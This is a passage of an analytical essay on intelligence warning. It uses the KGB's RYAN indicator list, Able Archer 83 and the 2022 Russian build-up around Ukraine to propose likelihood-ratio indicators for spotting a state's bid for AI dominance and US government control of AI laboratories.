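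*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study written for the CIA, traces the alarm to several causes. Early in 1981 the KGB used a computer program to estimate world trends, and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Soviet leaders also remembered Hitler's surprise attack of 1941. By 1983 they were worried about the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to station in West Germany. KGB headquarters calculated that missiles launched from America would leave about 20 minutes to react, but that a Pershing would reach its target in only four to six minutes.

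To be useful, a warning therefore had to come from the preparations, before anyone launched a missile. Headquarters insisted on hearing of these preparations "at a very early stage", and Fischer infers that the Soviet command meant to destroy the Pershings first. If he is right, a false alarm could have started the war that the operation was supposed to prevent.

### The signs the KGB looked for

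Much of the evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. In February 1983 Moscow sent his station chief a "strictly personal" telegram about RYAN, and Gordievsky smuggled it out of the embassy. CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of* reports that British intelligence officers wondered whether Moscow could really be so out of touch. Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew published the telegram in 1991 in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions*. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, notes that the book reproduces only the first page in Russian, but that files from the KGB and its allies broadly support his account.

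The telegram set London seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where British leaders might shelter, estimate how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the heads of churches and banks as well as the people who would take a nuclear decision.

The following year the KGB compiled a much longer catalogue and gave it to the Stasi, the East German security ministry. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) covers five areas, with entries such as these:

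- **Politics.** Former presidents arrive in Washington. Officials leave dinners early, and their cars fill the White House car park.
- **Armed forces.** Missile submarines leave port in a hurry. Bases post more guards and apply stricter rules for entry.
- **Intelligence services.** Western agencies try to establish exactly where Soviet leaders are. The American government cancels amateur radio licences.
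- **Civil defence.** The authorities run a mass campaign for blood donations. The largest museums close.
- **Economy.** Big banks move assets to Switzerland. Farmers slaughter livestock in large numbers and store the meat.

Accounts of RYAN often say it had 292 indicators. The primary source for that figure is the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), which records that East German intelligence was covering 226 of the 292 indicators in a "catalogue of signs of tensions". That catalogue was apparently the Stasi's own version of the list. The KGB's 1984 catalogue has 254 numbered entries, 57 general and 197 more specific.

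Some entries on the KGB's list would have been close to proof, such as the order to launch missiles or the arrival at NATO headquarters of a request to use nuclear weapons. The KGB listed the parked cars in the same format and did not mark any entry as more important than another.

The catalogue has no column for innocent explanations, though two entries exclude activity connected with large NATO exercises. Elsewhere, innocent explanations appear only as cover stories, with units staying in a high state of readiness "under the pretext" of an exercise and museums closing under the pretext of repairs. The instructions gave an officer who learned that a museum's repairs were real no reason to cross the entry off.

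Some signs were almost certain to appear. The supplement that the Stasi proposed in 1986 listed both interruptions and marked increases in Western soldiers' travel to East Berlin. It also listed efforts by Western intelligence services to keep to their usual routine when other events gave reason to expect more activity. If increased, decreased and unchanged activity all count as signs of an attack, watching activity can't help predict one.

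The list could also have missed a real attack. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness. He conceded that an attack might therefore come without many of the listed preparations (Wolf, 1984, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*). Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, had good reason to listen because his service was about to copy the list. A government striking with missiles already on alert would not need preparations such as slaughtering cattle, which would give the plan away. Fischer thought that the KGB's researchers were reusing the lessons of 1941, when an attacker had to mobilise.

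### How reports reached Moscow

Moscow required its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Headquarters was then alarmed by their reports and demanded more. Gordievsky called this a vicious circle, and an officer had good reason not to break it. Reporting that the lights were on late at a ministry carried no risk for him, but refusing to report it might have ended his career if war had come.

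Many of those involved were sceptical. Wolf wrote in his memoirs that he found the work a burdensome waste of time, but that nobody could discuss orders from above. Yuri Shvets, who served in the KGB's Washington station, remembered that RYAN took up an inordinate amount of time and that information from it went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.

How headquarters combined the reports is unknown. Schaefer and colleagues found no ranking of the indicators, no weights, and no number of sightings at which the KGB would have concluded that an attack was coming. The East Germans did count how many indicators they were able to watch, but this measured only effort, since a service could watch every indicator without learning anything about American intentions.

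There is some evidence against the vicious circle. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, dismissed RYAN as window dressing, consisting of regular reports that a given country was not about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. The surviving monthly summaries, which start in August 1986, are also fairly sober, and describe the Able Archer exercise of 1987 as a simulation. The reporting may always have been like this, or it may have calmed down after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. A summary from November 1983 could settle the question, but none is available.

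The system was still unfinished in early October 1983, when Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that his service had filled seven binders with ideas about RYAN but that the leadership had taken no central decisions. The Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983) records him saying that it was still unclear where the assessment centre would be. Some stations abroad, including the one in Bonn, therefore had to report every two weeks before the KGB had decided where their reports would be assessed.

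### Autumn 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The first Pershing missiles were due in West Germany by the end of the year. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was seriously ill.

On 23 October a suicide bomber drove a truck into the US Marine barracks at Beirut airport and killed 241 American servicemen. American commanders elsewhere tightened security at their bases. On 7 November NATO began Able Archer 83, a five-day exercise in which headquarters staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

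NATO held the exercise every year, but the 1983 version had some unusual features. Staff used a new message format for nuclear release, which a NATO school had taught to more than 50 officers in October. They put on protective clothing and moved to an alternative war headquarters in response to simulated chemical attacks. As part of the larger series of manoeuvres that included Able Archer, the United States had flown 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence. Nate Jones lists these details in his essay for Schaefer and colleagues and notes that several correspond to entries in the RYAN catalogue.

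Gordievsky says that on 8 or 9 November Moscow urgently telegraphed its stations in Western Europe that American bases were on alert. American forces were not on alert, though many bases had more guards than usual. In the version that he and Andrew published, headquarters suggested that the Americans might be worried about security after Beirut, that they might be preparing for army manoeuvres, or that the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun. It asked the stations to find out which explanation was right.

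Moscow did think of the right answer. Whoever wrote the telegram listed innocent explanations alongside the sign, though the standing instructions did not ask anyone to do this. But the stations had no list of observations that would distinguish a frightened garrison from an attacking one. They had only a list of things an attacker might do, and most of those would have drawn attention to the third explanation.

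Historians know of the telegram only from Gordievsky's recollection, and he was unsure of its date. The telegrams he published from before and after it make his account more credible. No one knows where Moscow got the idea of an alert.

Stronger evidence of alarm comes from the Soviet air force. American intelligence records described in Jones and Hoffman's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* show that during Able Archer the Soviet Union put fighter-bombers carrying nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany, with "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons". American air force officers in Europe noticed some unusual activity but decided not to raise their own alert level. The exercise ended on 11 November and the Soviet forces stood down.

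### How frightened Soviet leaders were

American intelligence agencies at first thought the fear was mostly for show. In a special estimate of May 1984, they jointly concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. They noted that the Soviet armed forces had not made general preparations for war, and they attributed much of the talk of war to propaganda. This was reasonable, since Moscow was trying to turn West Europeans against the Pershings.

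In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, reviewed the episode and disagreed. The board had little doubt that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviet Union, and thought the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without knowing it. It praised the air force officers for doing the right thing but said they had acted on instinct. It also criticised the analysts of 1984 for failing to explore other explanations and explaining away facts that did not fit. Heuer's procedure was supposed to prevent this mistake, which the KGB was making at the same time. The government kept the board's report secret until 2015.

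The historian Simon Miles rejected the war-scare reading in a 2020 article, *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He argued that RYAN was still more of a plan than a working system in November 1983, and that records from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, do not show leaders expecting an attack during the exercise. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, similarly concluded that there was no nuclear crisis and that RYAN could hardly have reported a supposed NATO attack, since it was not operational. Kryuchkov's remarks to the East Germans a month before the exercise support them, at least on the state of the system.

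Fischer concluded in 1997 that the war scare was real, but he later partly changed his mind. In his later essay for Schaefer and colleagues, he called himself the most culpable of those whom Gordievsky's telegrams had mesmerised, and cited what Soviet leaders had said in private. Andropov told the head of the Stasi in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate. He added that he might be wrong. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told a Politburo meeting in May 1983 that he thought the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. Fischer now thought the leaders had been nervous but not terrified. He wrote that their fear was genuine, though many of the threats they saw were exaggerated or imaginary.

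This reading seems the most likely, but neither remark dates from November 1983, and the loaded aircraft are hard to dismiss as theatre because Moscow did not publicise them. Still, they do not prove that anyone expected an attack. A commander who thought an attack very unlikely might still load his aircraft while NATO was rehearsing one, because he would have little time to react if he were wrong.

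RYAN probably contributed less to the danger than its reputation suggests. Only one false alarm has been reported, and nobody has traced its source. The indicators are not known to have changed any Politburo decision. Still, the design was bad, and an AI warning list could easily repeat its flaws.

### Design faults and how to correct them

The KGB wrote down what an attack would look like and left out what else would look the same. An AI list would repeat the mistake if its compilers put "withholds its strongest model" under signs of a bid for dominance and treated the developer's stated safety reasons as a pretext. The correction is to write the best innocent explanation beside each sign in advance and rate the sign against it. Three of the signs from 1983 would then look like this:

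| Indication | Probability if an attack is coming | Probability under the strongest benign explanation | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases tighten their security | High | High (precaution after Beirut) | High |
| NATO staffs rehearse nuclear release in November | High | High (annual exercise) | Medium |
| Crews load nuclear bombs onto extra aircraft | Medium | Low (precaution against the other side) | Medium |

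The first two have likelihood ratios near one. The third rates "low" rather than "very low" in the benign column, because Soviet crews did much the same thing that November, and the Soviet Union does not appear to have been planning an attack. With the earlier values for medium and low, its ratio is 5.

The explanation should also include a way to test it. If the Beirut bombing was the reason for the extra guards, they should have appeared at embassies and supply depots as well as missile sites, starting in late October. Preparing a nuclear strike would have given the United States no particular reason to protect an embassy in Africa. KGB officers could have checked by walking past the gates of a few of these sites.

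The catalogue also counted the same thing several times. A clampdown at American bases would match one entry under armed forces and two under intelligence services. If the host countries' armies did the same, that would match two more, one of them worded almost identically to the first. Because these signs are linked, as in the earlier arithmetic, all five together provide hardly more evidence than one. Dividing the catalogue into areas made this worse, because agreement between the military and intelligence lists would have looked like confirmation.

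Compilers can avoid double counting if they group signs by possible cause instead of by where an observer would see them. All the security measures that could follow from one theft or one bombing belong in a single group, which counts once. A judgement that a bid is under way should then require signs from at least two groups that no single innocent event could produce together. For AI, a laboratory's new locks and staff vetting would be one group, and the disappearance of researchers from several rival companies would be another.

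Officers had to report alarming signs and took no risk by doing so, so they reported them. The same can happen with AI even without an order to report alarming signs. An embassy told to watch for a bid for dominance will find something to report, and a think tank attracts more attention by reporting a sign of danger than by reporting that nothing happened. The KGB found a partial remedy in 1984. Wolf recorded that Moscow decided to keep the list of indicators at headquarters and give stations abroad only general assignments derived from it, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid boilerplate reports.

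A better remedy would be to have collectors count the same things on a fixed schedule, whatever they find. Analysts cannot tell whether the number of lit windows at a ministry tonight is unusual unless they know the number on an ordinary night. The Stasi accepted this principle, noting in 1986 that analysts could judge unusual events only against a continuously observed normal situation. For AI, the equivalent would be a monthly count of, say, each laboratory's papers, job advertisements and model releases. People who did not collect the figures should judge them, and their superiors should give them as much credit for correctly reporting no change as for raising a correct alarm.

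By 1984 Shapkin wanted to cut the list to signs that an attack could not do without. This would have solved only part of the problem, because ordinary activity can produce the same signs. Chips and electricity, for example, are needed both for a bid for dominance through AI and for selling chatbots, so they are informative mainly when they are missing.

RYAN had no rule for standing down. Gordievsky thought it was winding down in 1984, but in July of that year the KGB created a new division for it and earmarked 300 posts for the work across the organisation. A RYAN report in September 1987 covered the planned elimination of the class of missile that had made the operation urgent. In April 1989, officers were still filing reports on indications of a surprise nuclear attack.

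If Moscow believed on 9 November that a countdown to nuclear attack might have begun, the absence of an attack by December was strong evidence that it had not. A bid for dominance has no comparable deadline, because it might take years, and a suspicious analyst can always say that it is still at an early stage. The compilers of an AI warning list therefore have to set their own deadlines. Each indication should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless someone finds fresh evidence for it. The compilers should also write down beforehand which observations would lower the estimated likelihood of a bid, such as a laboratory releasing a model it had withheld or a government admitting foreign inspectors, and who has the authority to end the alert when enough of these have occurred.

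## A warning that proved right: Russia's build-up around Ukraine, 2021–2022

RYAN's officers spent years looking for an attack that nobody was planning. In the winter of 2021–2022, by contrast, American and British intelligence correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine. The invasion began on 24 February 2022, from several directions, much as they had predicted. French, German and Ukrainian officials had followed the same build-up and had mostly expected Russia to stop short of invading.

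Russia's troop build-up that winter had three possible explanations. Russia might have been preparing to invade. It might have been bluffing, massing an army to extract concessions from Ukraine or NATO without intending to use it. Or it might have been holding military exercises, as it said.

### The build-up in order

In the spring of 2021 Russia moved troops towards Ukraine, as many as 80,000 by Ukrainian estimates, and called the move a surprise check of its forces. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) notes that analysts thought the force was larger than the one that took Crimea in 2014. No invasion followed, although some of the troops and equipment stayed near the border. Analysts could see the build-up in satellite images but had little idea what Moscow wanted.

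The secret evidence improved that summer. One intelligence official interviewed for the BBC's *Ukraine* recalls seeing "a small group of senior people planning for a full military invasion". In September Russia held Zapad-21, one of a series of large annual exercises, partly in Belarus. When it ended, several of the best-known units did not return to their bases, and large stocks of ammunition stayed behind. By October, according to Gustafson and colleagues, American officials believed the Russians expected to take Kyiv in 72 hours.

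Russia had 90,000 troops near the border by early November, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). An American briefing that reached the *Washington Post* in December gave a lower figure, 70,000, presumably because it counted different units, but said that Russia could have up to 175,000 in place for an offensive early in 2022. In January Russia sent troops several thousand kilometres from its far east to Belarus, officially for joint drills (Isachenkov, *Russia moves more troops westward amid Ukraine tensions*, 2022).

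Satellite images also showed the support units that an army needs to keep fighting arriving, and the Pentagon spoke of "medical support". On 28 January, three American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies to its formations near Ukraine.

In mid-February Russia announced that troops were leaving the border area. General Hockenhull, who had headed British defence intelligence, recalled in his speech *How open-source intelligence has shaped the Russia-Ukraine war* that amateur and commercial analysts quickly showed the claim was false and that the troops were moving into better positions for an invasion. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* reports that a few days later American intelligence officials said Russian commanders had received orders to proceed, and President Biden told reporters he was "convinced" that Putin had decided on war.

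The table rates each sign under the three explanations.

| Sign | Invasion | Coercive bluff | Exercise | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 troops gather near the border | High | High | Medium | High |
| Units and ammunition stay behind after an exercise | High | High | Low | High |
| Troops cross the country to Belarus | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Supply units and field hospitals arrive | High | Medium | Medium | High |
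| Blood supplies arrive | High | Low | Very low | Low |
| A small group plans to conquer the whole country | High | Low | Very low | Low |
| Russia announces a withdrawal while units move into attack positions | Medium | Low | Very low | High |
| Commanders receive orders to proceed | High | Very low | Very low | Low |

### Why blood was better evidence than troops

The troop count was weak evidence for telling an invasion from a bluff. Keeping 100,000 soldiers in the field through a winter is very expensive, but the expense did not rule out a bluff, because a bluff needs a visible army and the other side will take a more expensive one more seriously. Russia had also assembled a force of similar size the previous spring and had not attacked.

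Blood is cheap by comparison, but red cells last only about six weeks in a refrigerator, so an army that sends them forward must soon use them, replace them or throw them away. An army has little reason to do this for an exercise or a bluff. An exercise produces few casualties, and a bluff gains only from preparations that the opponent notices. Satellite images don't show what is inside a field hospital's refrigerator.

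Ben Hodges, a retired American general, made a narrower claim in VOA's *Officials Say Russia Moved Blood Supplies Near Ukraine, Adding to US Concern*. He said that having blood at hand did not guarantee an attack, but that Russia would not attack without it. His claim concerns the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing blood supplies if an attack is coming. It makes the absence of blood a good reason to doubt an imminent invasion, but leaves open how often a bluffing army would send some. A careful bluffer might send blood because Western analysts look for it. Treating blood supplies as a warning sign was not new to Moscow, since the KGB had told its own officers to find out how much blood British blood banks held. The table therefore rates the probability of seeing blood supplies under a bluff as "low" rather than "very low".

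The report was also hard to check. It came from anonymous officials, and Ukraine's defence ministry said its own monitoring had recorded nothing of the kind. The ministry called such stories psychological warfare meant to cause panic, according to Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*. Michael Kofman, an American specialist on the Russian military, began his comment in The Jewish Press (2022) with "If true". He thought Russia might be able to attack within a few weeks, though he noted some elements were still missing.

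If the report was true, the blood also helped analysts estimate when the attack would come. Ammunition can be stored for years, but blood that arrived in January would be useless by March. If March had come without an invasion or a fresh delivery, analysts would have had a reason to think an invasion less likely.

The false withdrawal deserves more attention than it usually gets, because anyone with access to commercial satellite images could check whether the troops had left. Pretending to withdraw troops gives a government surprise if it is about to attack, but gains it little if it is bluffing, because a bluffing government wants its opponent to keep believing in the threat. Russia might have made the announcement to calm markets or delay sanctions, but that is a less natural explanation.

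### What secret sources added

Hockenhull thought that open sources had been strong on what was happening, where and when, but that commentators struggled to explain why or to predict what would come next. Governments needed secret sources for that. The most useful secret information concerned Russia's plans for after the fighting. Britain published details of a Russian scheme to install named individuals as a puppet government in Kyiv, which Russia would not have needed if the build-up had been a bluff or an exercise.

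The officials who obtained this information have not said how. Former intelligence officers told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted the United States could listen to Putin himself. They thought it more likely that American agencies had intercepted the communications of others in his government and armed forces. Orders for an invasion on this scale had to pass through more and more people, and each step was another chance to intercept them. Even so, Moscow told few people about the plan. One official told the BBC that some Russians first heard of it from William Burns, the CIA director, when he went to Moscow in November to warn against it.

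Secret sources could not reveal Putin's decision because he had not yet made it. In December Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the Russian government was seriously planning an operation but that Putin had not decided to go ahead. Estonia's foreign intelligence service judged that Russian forces would be ready from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision. The Americans were less successful at predicting the date. Officials thought 20 January likely, and Biden told allies that the attack might come on 16 February.

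These accounts come mostly from officials who benefit from presenting the warning as a success, and outsiders cannot check them against the original intelligence. But the agencies published much of their case before the invasion, including the figure of 175,000 troops and the plan to replace the government, so they could not have adjusted those predictions afterwards.

### Why other governments doubted it

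French military intelligence accepted the size of the build-up but disagreed about its purpose, thinking that Russia was putting pressure on President Zelensky. Its later director said that the service had a clear and comprehensive picture of the build-up going back to the Zapad exercises. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, admitted after the invasion that the Americans had been right. The Independent's *France’s military spy chief ‘forced out after failing to predict Ukraine war’* reports his explanation that his services had thought an invasion would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. According to Gustafson and colleagues, intelligence from allies changed French minds only on the evening before the attack.

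The German position is harder to reconstruct. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not decided to. Shortly before the invasion he reportedly told Burns that Russia would not invade, and he was in Kyiv for talks when the invasion began. He has since said that his service was confident of a large invasion two weeks in advance, which is hard to reconcile with either his reported remark to Burns or his trip to Kyiv. In 2023 he described the American and British assessments as a little more courageous than his own service's, and pointed out that they had got earlier dates wrong.

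Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, estimated in late January that about 112,000 Russian troops were near the border, or 130,000 including the navy and air force. He said the only significant difference from the previous spring was the situation in Belarus. His deputy, Hanna Maliar, thought the force was too small for a full offensive. According to War on the Rocks, Reznikov was still saying three days before the invasion that no attack was imminent. Ukrainian commanders expected heavier fighting in the east and thought the troops north of Kyiv were a diversion.

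Zelensky later said, "At the time we thought these were threats." He was also trying to prevent a panic that would damage the economy, so his public statements that January may not fully reflect what he believed.

The doubters had good reasons. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), who had themselves thought an invasion unlikely, surveyed expert forecasts from the months before it in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*. They found that most experts had also thought it unlikely, largely because it would do Russia so much harm. The experts were right about the harm, but the Russian leadership accepted more risk than they assumed and expected a less damaging war than it got. Maliar was arguably right too, since the force proved too small to take Kyiv.

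American intelligence correctly predicted the invasion but badly misjudged the war. It expected Kyiv to fall within a week or two, according to The Intercept (2022), and withdrew some of its people from Ukraine. The error may even have helped the warning, because an invasion expected to succeed in days looks less irrational than one expected to fail. But the warning depended on how the Russians saw their own chances, and the Americans had evidence of what they thought. Those who doubted that Russia would invade made much the same mistake as the Israeli analysts of 1973.

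Bayes' rule helps show how reasonable people could disagree. If the chance of seeing the blood supplies was 0.9 before an invasion and 0.1 in a bluff, they were nine times as likely before an invasion. An analyst who had put the chance of invasion at 30 per cent would then raise it to 79 per cent. One who had started at 5 per cent, because the idea seemed mad, would raise it to only 32 per cent and could still say that Russia was probably bluffing. A second independent sign of the same strength, such as the plan for a puppet government, would take the second analyst to 81 per cent.

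The second sign did not have that effect in Paris or Berlin, partly because Washington and London could not tell their allies where the information came from. The allies also remembered Iraq. A French or German analyst who suspected the Americans were exaggerating again would treat the secret evidence as weak and have only the troop numbers to judge from.

### A test for hostile plans

The general test is to look for acts that would make little sense unless the hostile plan were real. The analyst asks what a state would gain from the act under each innocent explanation. If it would gain nothing, or less than it gives up, then the probability of the act without a hostile plan, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, is low.

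The cost of a preparation has to be judged against what it would achieve if the state were only bluffing. Russia's blood supplies were better evidence of a planned invasion than its far more expensive army, because massed troops could put pressure on Ukraine without a war, while blood supplies would add little to the threat. Secrecy is also evidence of intent, since a state that conceals a preparation can hardly be making it to impress anyone. The analyst also has to consider the best innocent explanation available, or they will repeat the error made over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

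The absence of such an act is weaker evidence. Preparing for sanctions should have been an obvious step for a government about to start a war, but Driedger and Polianskii point out that Russia did not move significant assets out of Western institutions before the invasion. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves within days. An analyst who took the untouched reserves as a sign of peaceful intentions would have been wrong. Russia had left them in place because the Kremlin did not expect sanctions that severe.

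### Possible equivalents in AI

Applying the test to AI is reasoning by analogy. Four candidates seem worth considering.

**Forgoing large revenue from a model that is safe to sell.** Frontier models cost a great deal to train, and a developer normally wants the money back. If it kept a safe, finished model from customers for a year, commercial motives would be a poor explanation, particularly if a government were quietly covering the loss. But outsiders would struggle to judge whether the model was safe, because the developer knows far more about what it can do, and a sincere worry about misuse would produce the same behaviour. A developer might also lack the computing power to serve the model. The sign is only useful if independent testers have examined the model and found no serious danger, and if the developer has computing power to spare.

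A state that expected its rivals to respond to a bid for dominance with sanctions, cyberattacks or force might stockpile chips and spare parts, move its reserves home and recall its researchers from abroad. But a state that only feared export controls would also stockpile chips, as ordinary industrial policy. Recalling researchers would be more telling, because it would sacrifice access to foreign knowledge that a state only trying to catch up would want to keep. An overconfident government might skip these preparations altogether, as in Russia's case.

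**Hardening or dispersing data centres beyond commercial need.** Training a large model is easiest when the chips are close together. Spreading them over many sites makes training harder and more expensive, and putting them underground costs even more. Developers already disperse some of their computing because few places can supply enough electricity. An analyst would therefore have to look for dispersal where power is plentiful, or for air defences and underground halls that no insurer or customer would demand. Even these signs would not show who expected to attack whom. A government that wanted only its own safety might protect its data centres because it feared that a rival would make a bid for dominance or try to stop it.

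**Planning for military use before the capability exists** is the closest counterpart to the list of ministers for Kyiv. Officials might assign units to operate a system that no laboratory has yet built, select targets for it in a rival's nuclear command network, or draft the terms they would impose once the rival could not resist. Armed forces write contingency plans for many wars they do not intend to fight, so a staff study would mean little. Detailed plans for making the advantage permanent would be harder to explain, because a state that wanted only to deter attack would not need them.

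The analogy with AI fails at an important point, because Russia could not invade without moving soldiers, fuel and perishable blood supplies to the border, whereas a state can put software to hostile use without visible mobilisation. A model that helps programmers find security flaws one day could search for flaws in a rival's power grid the next, on the same chips in the same building. If the operators diverted computing power from customers, outsiders might notice slower service, but service slows for many reasons.

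Fewer people would also have to know about an AI operation. If the former officers are right, the Russian plan leaked because orders spread through a large organisation. A small team at one laboratory could direct an AI operation, and the more staff work its models did, the fewer human conversations there would be to overhear.

This problem is most serious for cyber operations. If a decisive strategic advantage also required new weapons, such as missile defences good enough to stop nuclear retaliation, the state would have to build factories, test the weapons and deploy them. Warning analysts know how to watch for these steps, but the signs might appear only after the state's lead in AI had become too large to close.

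| Indication | Probability if there is a bid | Probability under the strongest benign explanation | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer with spare capacity forgoes large revenue from a model that testers judge safe | Medium | Low (commercial advantage) | Low |
| A state prepares to absorb retaliation | Medium | Medium (industrial policy) | Medium |
| Data centres are hardened or dispersed beyond commercial need | Medium | Medium (precaution) | High |
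| Officials plan how to use a future AI capability to subdue rivals permanently | High | Low (precaution) | Low |

With the values used for the blood supplies, the last indication has a ratio of 9 and would raise an initial estimate of 2 per cent to about 16 per cent. The first would count about as much as the joint disappearance of leading researchers from rival laboratories. Satellites could detect hardened data centres far more easily than spies could obtain such plans, but on these ratings the data centres would not change the estimate.

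## Government control of AI laboratories: the United States, 2024–2026

Americans have published several plans for a state-led AI project. None is government policy, but they are the closest thing to a doctrine that a foreign analyst has for any AI indicator. A government takeover of the laboratories would also be harder to hide than most steps towards a bid for dominance, because the companies have thousands of employees, outside investors and paying customers.

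Between 2024 and 2026, the US government punished one laboratory, discussed buying shares in others, and helped choose the head of the company that makes most of their chips. As far as the public record shows, it did not take control of any laboratory.

### What a state-led project might look like

In "The Project", an essay in Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks this could happen without literal nationalisation. He expects the Pentagon to deal with the laboratories much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, the laboratories to merge more or less "voluntarily", and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

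Aschenbrenner's reasons for a government project are mostly protective. He argues that a start-up cannot keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. But he also wants the project to win a race against authoritarian states and then enforce a non-proliferation regime on the rest of the world. An official in Beijing could reasonably call that a bid for dominance, since rivals would face a weapon that Aschenbrenner describes as decisive and would have no right to build their own.

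The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar, non-binding proposal in its annual report of November 2024. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest procurement priority. Congress has not publicly funded such a programme.

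Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had earlier written about AI risk for the State Department, published *America's Superintelligence Project* in 2025. The report examines what an effort of this kind would need, focusing on the weak security of laboratories and data centres against Chinese espionage and sabotage, and on who would hold authority over the finished system.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes two government takeovers that would look different from outside. In China, the leadership merges the country's best AI companies into a collective and moves their researchers to a secure zone beside a nuclear power station. In the United States, the leading company keeps its name and its chief executive. After China steals one of its models, military and intelligence staff join its security team. Officials consider nationalising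 the company but hold off, and later share decisions with it through an oversight committee. In one of the two endings, the president uses emergency powers to give the company much of its rivals' computing power.

The fictional American company keeps releasing products to the public after government officials have moved in. If this is realistic, continued product releases are poor evidence that a laboratory is independent of the government.

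### The forecasting workshop

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports an attempt to estimate how likely such a project is. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy met online for three hours. The experts' past employers included the Pentagon, the CIA and a national laboratory. The organisers asked participants to suppose that someone in the United States had developed, by the end of 2035, an AI system that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project had built and acquired the first one.

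The definition required the government to decide when to start and stop developing the model, and to obtain the finished model to use as it saw fit. A law obliging companies to hand over a copy would not have counted, and neither would a power to halt training that the president never used.

The participants' average estimate was 34 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 11 to 61. The policy experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28. The participants divided the total among five forms.

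| Form of government-led project | Probability | A leading objection from participants |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | Rival companies may not work well together |
| One private contractor | 9% | The government will not want to pick a winner |
| A government laboratory from start to finish | 4% | Government laboratories lack the talent and chips |
| A company nationalised partway through | 4% | The political climate is hostile |
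| A company compelled by law | 3% | The political climate is hostile |

Before settling on their answers, the participants saw how 35 past American innovations had come about. The organisers had sorted these into five reference classes, groups of earlier cases that resemble the new one in some respect. The government had led 78 per cent of the very expensive projects, 63 per cent of the ambitious scientific ones, 57 per cent of technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, and 40 per cent of general-purpose technologies, but only 23 per cent of notable AI systems. Weighting the classes equally produced an estimate of 59 per cent.

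Eight of the eleven raised their overall forecasts slightly after seeing this record, and their first answers predicted their last ones very well. Their caution seems justified, because several of the classes draw heavily on the mid-twentieth century, when the government paid for far more of the country's research, and none of the 35 cases was a nationalisation. The participants also gave a 46 per cent chance that the armed forces or an intelligence agency would control the project if there was one.

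Eleven people, some found through the organisers' professional networks, are a small sample for any estimate. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* notes that the forecasting site Metaculus, using a somewhat different question, put the chance of a government project at 13 per cent.

The workshop's 34 per cent estimate covers any government-led project, whether or not the government seeks dominance. It includes one meant only to keep pace with China or to keep a dangerous system out of private hands. The estimate is still useful to a warning analyst because it limits how much a takeover should raise the probability of a bid for dominance. If the estimate is right, seeing a government-led project can multiply that probability by at most 1 divided by 0.34, or about three. An analyst who began at 2 per cent would end at about 6 per cent at most, and only by assuming that every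 bid takes the form of a government-led project.

Rarer forms of government control could raise the estimated probability of a bid for dominance by more. Nationalisation partway through, forecast at 4 per cent, could in principle multiply it by 25. If three in ten bids involved such a nationalisation, seeing one would raise the estimate from 2 per cent to 15 per cent. These figures depend on the forecasts. If the chance of any government-led project is 11 per cent, the bottom of the participants' range, seeing one could multiply the estimate by nine. At the top of the range, it could multiply the estimate by less than two.

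### The Genesis Mission

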